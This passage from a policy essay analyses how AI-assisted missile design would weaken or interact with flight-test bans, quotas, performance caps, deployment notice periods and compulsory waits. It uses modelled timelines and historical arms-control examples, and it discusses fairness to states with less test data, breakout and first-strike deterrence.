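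Overlap reduces the time saved by faster design. If the last quarter of design and manufacture took place during the flights, the old programme would take 72 months and the faster one 41. AI would then save 31 months, compared with 41 months without overlap.

Under a quota, early deployment is the greater problem. A state limited to one test flight a year that fielded its missile after the eighth of 12 planned flights would finish in 103 months instead of 151. A stricter quota increases the time a state can save by skipping its remaining tests.

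Engineers could also redesign the missile between flights. If a new design takes seven months and flights are a year apart, they could test a substantially different missile each time. A yearly quota would limit how many designs they could test in flight, but not how many they could produce.

### What each form of limit leaves open

A state could limit testing with a ban, a quota or a cap on performance. It could also let testing continue but delay deployment, by promising notice or a compulsory wait. The table applies each rule to the faster programmes in the model. The notice period is three years, and the state announces its plans on the day design begins. The wait is two years from the last test.

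| Rule | With 12 flights | With four flights | With no flights | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 43 months | 19 months | 7 months | Everything |
| Ban on tests | Never | Never | 7 | Design, simulation and untested weapons |
| One flight a year | 151 | 55 | 7 | What each flight tries; early deployment |
| Cap on speed, range or yield | 43 if below the cap | 19 if below the cap | 7 | Anything below the cap, and estimates of what lies above it |
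| Three years' notice of deployment | 43 | 36 | 36 | All design and testing |
| Two-year wait after the last test | 67 | 43 | 7 | Production during the wait; untested weapons |

Quotas can be much looser than one flight a year. Carter (1977), in *SALT Negotiations With the Soviet Union*, said that his quota of six test firings a year covered medium-range missiles as well as intercontinental ones. Six flights a year is faster than the pace in the model, so this quota would not have delayed a single new missile.

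But a country would have had to share those six flights among all its missiles. The Air Force wanted seven a year for the MX alone, to have a 90 per cent chance over three years of seeing a failure if reliability fell by 10 per cent. That chance is P = 1 − (1 − d)ᴺ, where d is the fall in reliability and N is the total number of flights. With one flight a year, reliability would have had to fall by about 54 per cent for the Air Force to have the same chance of seeing a failure. A quota on the whole force makes a government choose between checking its old missiles and developing new ones.

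**Caps on performance** have the longest record, including 150 kilotons for nuclear tests and 5 km per second for the targets in missile defence tests. Simulation undermines these caps more directly than it undermines other rules, because engineers can calculate how a weapon would perform above the cap.

**Notice periods** add very little delay to slow programmes, but they affect even weapons that nobody tests. Péczeli (2024), in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies*, describes a proposal by Linton Brooks, former head of NNSA, for a missile defence treaty. The United States and Russia would tell each other how many interceptors they planned to deploy over perhaps ten years, and where. Neither could change its plans without about three years' notice. Each country would still have to detect undeclared deployments by satellite, which is easier for interceptor silos than for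 a new warhead inside an old missile.

Giving notice of tests is a much smaller commitment than limiting them. In 1977 the two governments also agreed to study a system for announcing missile tests, perhaps 24 hours ahead, but a day's notice doesn't slow a weapon's development.

**A compulsory wait** between the last test flight and deployment would have given negotiators some of the time they lacked over MIRVs. But a state could build missiles during the wait and deploy hundreds on the day it ended. The parties would also need to agree which flight counted as the last. A workable rule might forbid deployment within two years of any development flight, with an exemption for routine flights of missiles already in service.

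Negotiators have considered banning deployment while still allowing testing. During the SALT II talks, the Soviet side accepted an American proposal for a three-year ban on deploying mobile launchers for intercontinental missiles, but not on testing them, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*. Both countries could have finished their tests during those three years and deployed as soon as the ban expired.

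Combining a test limit with a deployment limit can close some of these gaps. FAS's *Inessential Equivalence, Rigid Response, Firing on Warning, and Waste* (1975) proposed a ten-year halt to deploying new missiles, along with a quota on test flights large enough to allow some checks on old ones. The quota would have made it hard to perfect a new missile during the halt, and skipping tests would have brought no reward because the new missile could not be deployed.

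The choice also depends on how quickly states can agree. Bugos (2023), in *Arms Control Tomorrow*, expected that governments could agree on norms, unilateral declarations and similar measures for new weapons within five years, but might need ten years or longer for more formal arrangements. In ten years, a state could complete six of the model's 19-month programmes in a row. Péczeli notes that informal commitments are quicker to negotiate but easier to reverse, and usually lack verification. States may therefore have to start with a declared notice period or a pause, and a treaty might follow later or not at all.

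### States with less test data

India's complaint about the nuclear test ban applies to missiles too. A state with many past tests and good simulations needs fewer new flights, so a limit constrains it less.

In the model, if there is no limit, a better-equipped state that needs four flights finishes 24 months before a rival that needs 12. Limiting each state to one flight a year would quadruple that lead to 96 months, even though the quota looks equal.

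A larger quota for the trailing state would fix this, but the leading state has little reason to offer one. Limits on deployment are fairer. A two-year wait leaves the lead at 24 months, and a three-year notice period cuts it to seven months because the notice period delays only the faster state. The objection is therefore strong against quotas and bans but fairly weak against waits and notice periods.

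### Weapons that nobody has tested enough

A limit on testing could make weapons more dangerous if states deploy them anyway. *Just preparation for war and AI-enabled weapons* argues that states have a moral duty to test AI-enabled weapons rigorously before deployment, and again before using them in new surroundings. Soldiers may not realise when an AI model is failing in unfamiliar conditions. The paper also warns that a state which feels threatened by a rival's AI may rush its own weapons into service with too little testing. A treaty that made tests scarce would give that state another reason to skip them.

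The paper is about weapons that use AI to help choose targets. A missile whose shape came from an AI design tool may have no AI on board. With such a missile, the danger is the more ordinary one that it might break up or land in the wrong place. Engineers can also do much of the testing of targeting software on the ground or from aircraft, and a limit on long-range missile flights would not affect those tests. The objection is a good one for weapons that need full flights to check their targeting.

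An exemption for safety tests would be hard to police, since a safety flight and a development flight can look identical. States could instead require a minimum number of declared flights before deployment, so that skipping tests would break the agreement rather than get around it. This would work best for a missile that looks new from outside, because satellites could detect that it had entered service without the required flights.

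### Breakout

A test ban lets a state finish its design legally and keep it ready. If the state then leaves the agreement, it only has to complete the test flights. In the model, 12 flights take 36 months and four take 12 months. If the state can fly every month, four flights take only four months, and the missile might enter service while other states are still arguing over the first launch.

Faster design also helps the state that has to respond. Suppose a rival starts work only when it sees the first forbidden flight:

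| Tools | Time for the state that breaks out | Time for the rival | How far behind the rival finishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use old methods, with 12 flights | 36 months | 84 months | 48 months |
| Both have fast design, with four flights | 12 | 19 | 7 |
| Only the state that breaks out has fast design and needs four flights | 12 | 84 | 72 |

When both states have the new tools, the warning is shorter but the advantage from cheating is much smaller. A state that alone has them gains more from cheating than it used to. Its rival can reduce the risk by keeping its own design ready, which a test limit allows, but two states with finished designs may each suspect the other of preparing to break out of the limit. The figures also assume that factories can produce the missile as fast as engineers can design it, which is doubtful for a large force.

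Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to cheat on any AI agreement while American law makes the United States comply. Cheating is less of a problem for a limit on missile flights, because other states would probably see the forbidden launches. But early detection is useful only if someone is willing to act on it, and Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was breaking the Treaty of Versailles and imposed no serious penalty.

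### Counting something that can't be counted

Dodge and Hochberg also argue that AI is a general-purpose capability, so the "count-and-cap" approach of arms control doesn't suit it. The same model can draft a legal document and then help design a protein, and inspectors would find no difference in the model afterwards. According to the article, Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote the section that makes this argument, and Dodge and Hochberg edited it.

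Critics are mostly right that inspectors cannot count AI, but a flight-test limit only requires counting launches, whatever tools the designers used. Péczeli agrees that inspectors cannot count many enabling technologies, yet she still thinks binding limits could work for some hypersonic missiles. The objection does apply to small drones and software updates, where AI is much of what makes the weapon new.

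### Whether doubt discourages a first strike

One argument for test limits is that unreliable weapons are safer for the world because doubts about the stockpile make a disarming first strike less likely. Owens describes this argument in *U.S. Nuclear Testing*, a Heritage Foundation paper in favour of testing.

Some invented numbers show why it might be true. Suppose an attacker aims two warheads at each of 1,000 silos and that failures are independent. If each warhead has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, about 10 silos survive. If the chance falls to 60 per cent, about 160 survive. If a country retaliates against cities with 100 warheads, the same drop reduces the number that work only from 90 to 60. Doubt therefore does far more harm to a first strike, which has to work almost perfectly, than to retaliation.

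An attacker could make up for this by using more warheads. If it aimed four at each silo, each with a 60 per cent chance of destroying it, only about 26 silos would survive. A limit on tests would therefore discourage a first strike more if the parties also limited the number of warheads.

Owens thinks that doubt about whether weapons work weakens deterrence. He says more than a third of the warhead designs introduced into the American stockpile since 1958 had reliability problems, and that testing is the only way to be sure of the weapons. Dombey noted that the MX might deter the Soviet Union less if Soviet leaders thought it was deteriorating. This worry seems overstated for a country with hundreds of other warheads, since an enemy could hardly count on all of them failing. It is more serious for a small force whose missiles all share one design.

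The argument also assumes that leaders will feel the doubt. If engineers tell them that a simulation has replaced the missing tests, they may be as confident as if the missile had flown dozens of times, even if it has a fault that the simulation did not reveal.
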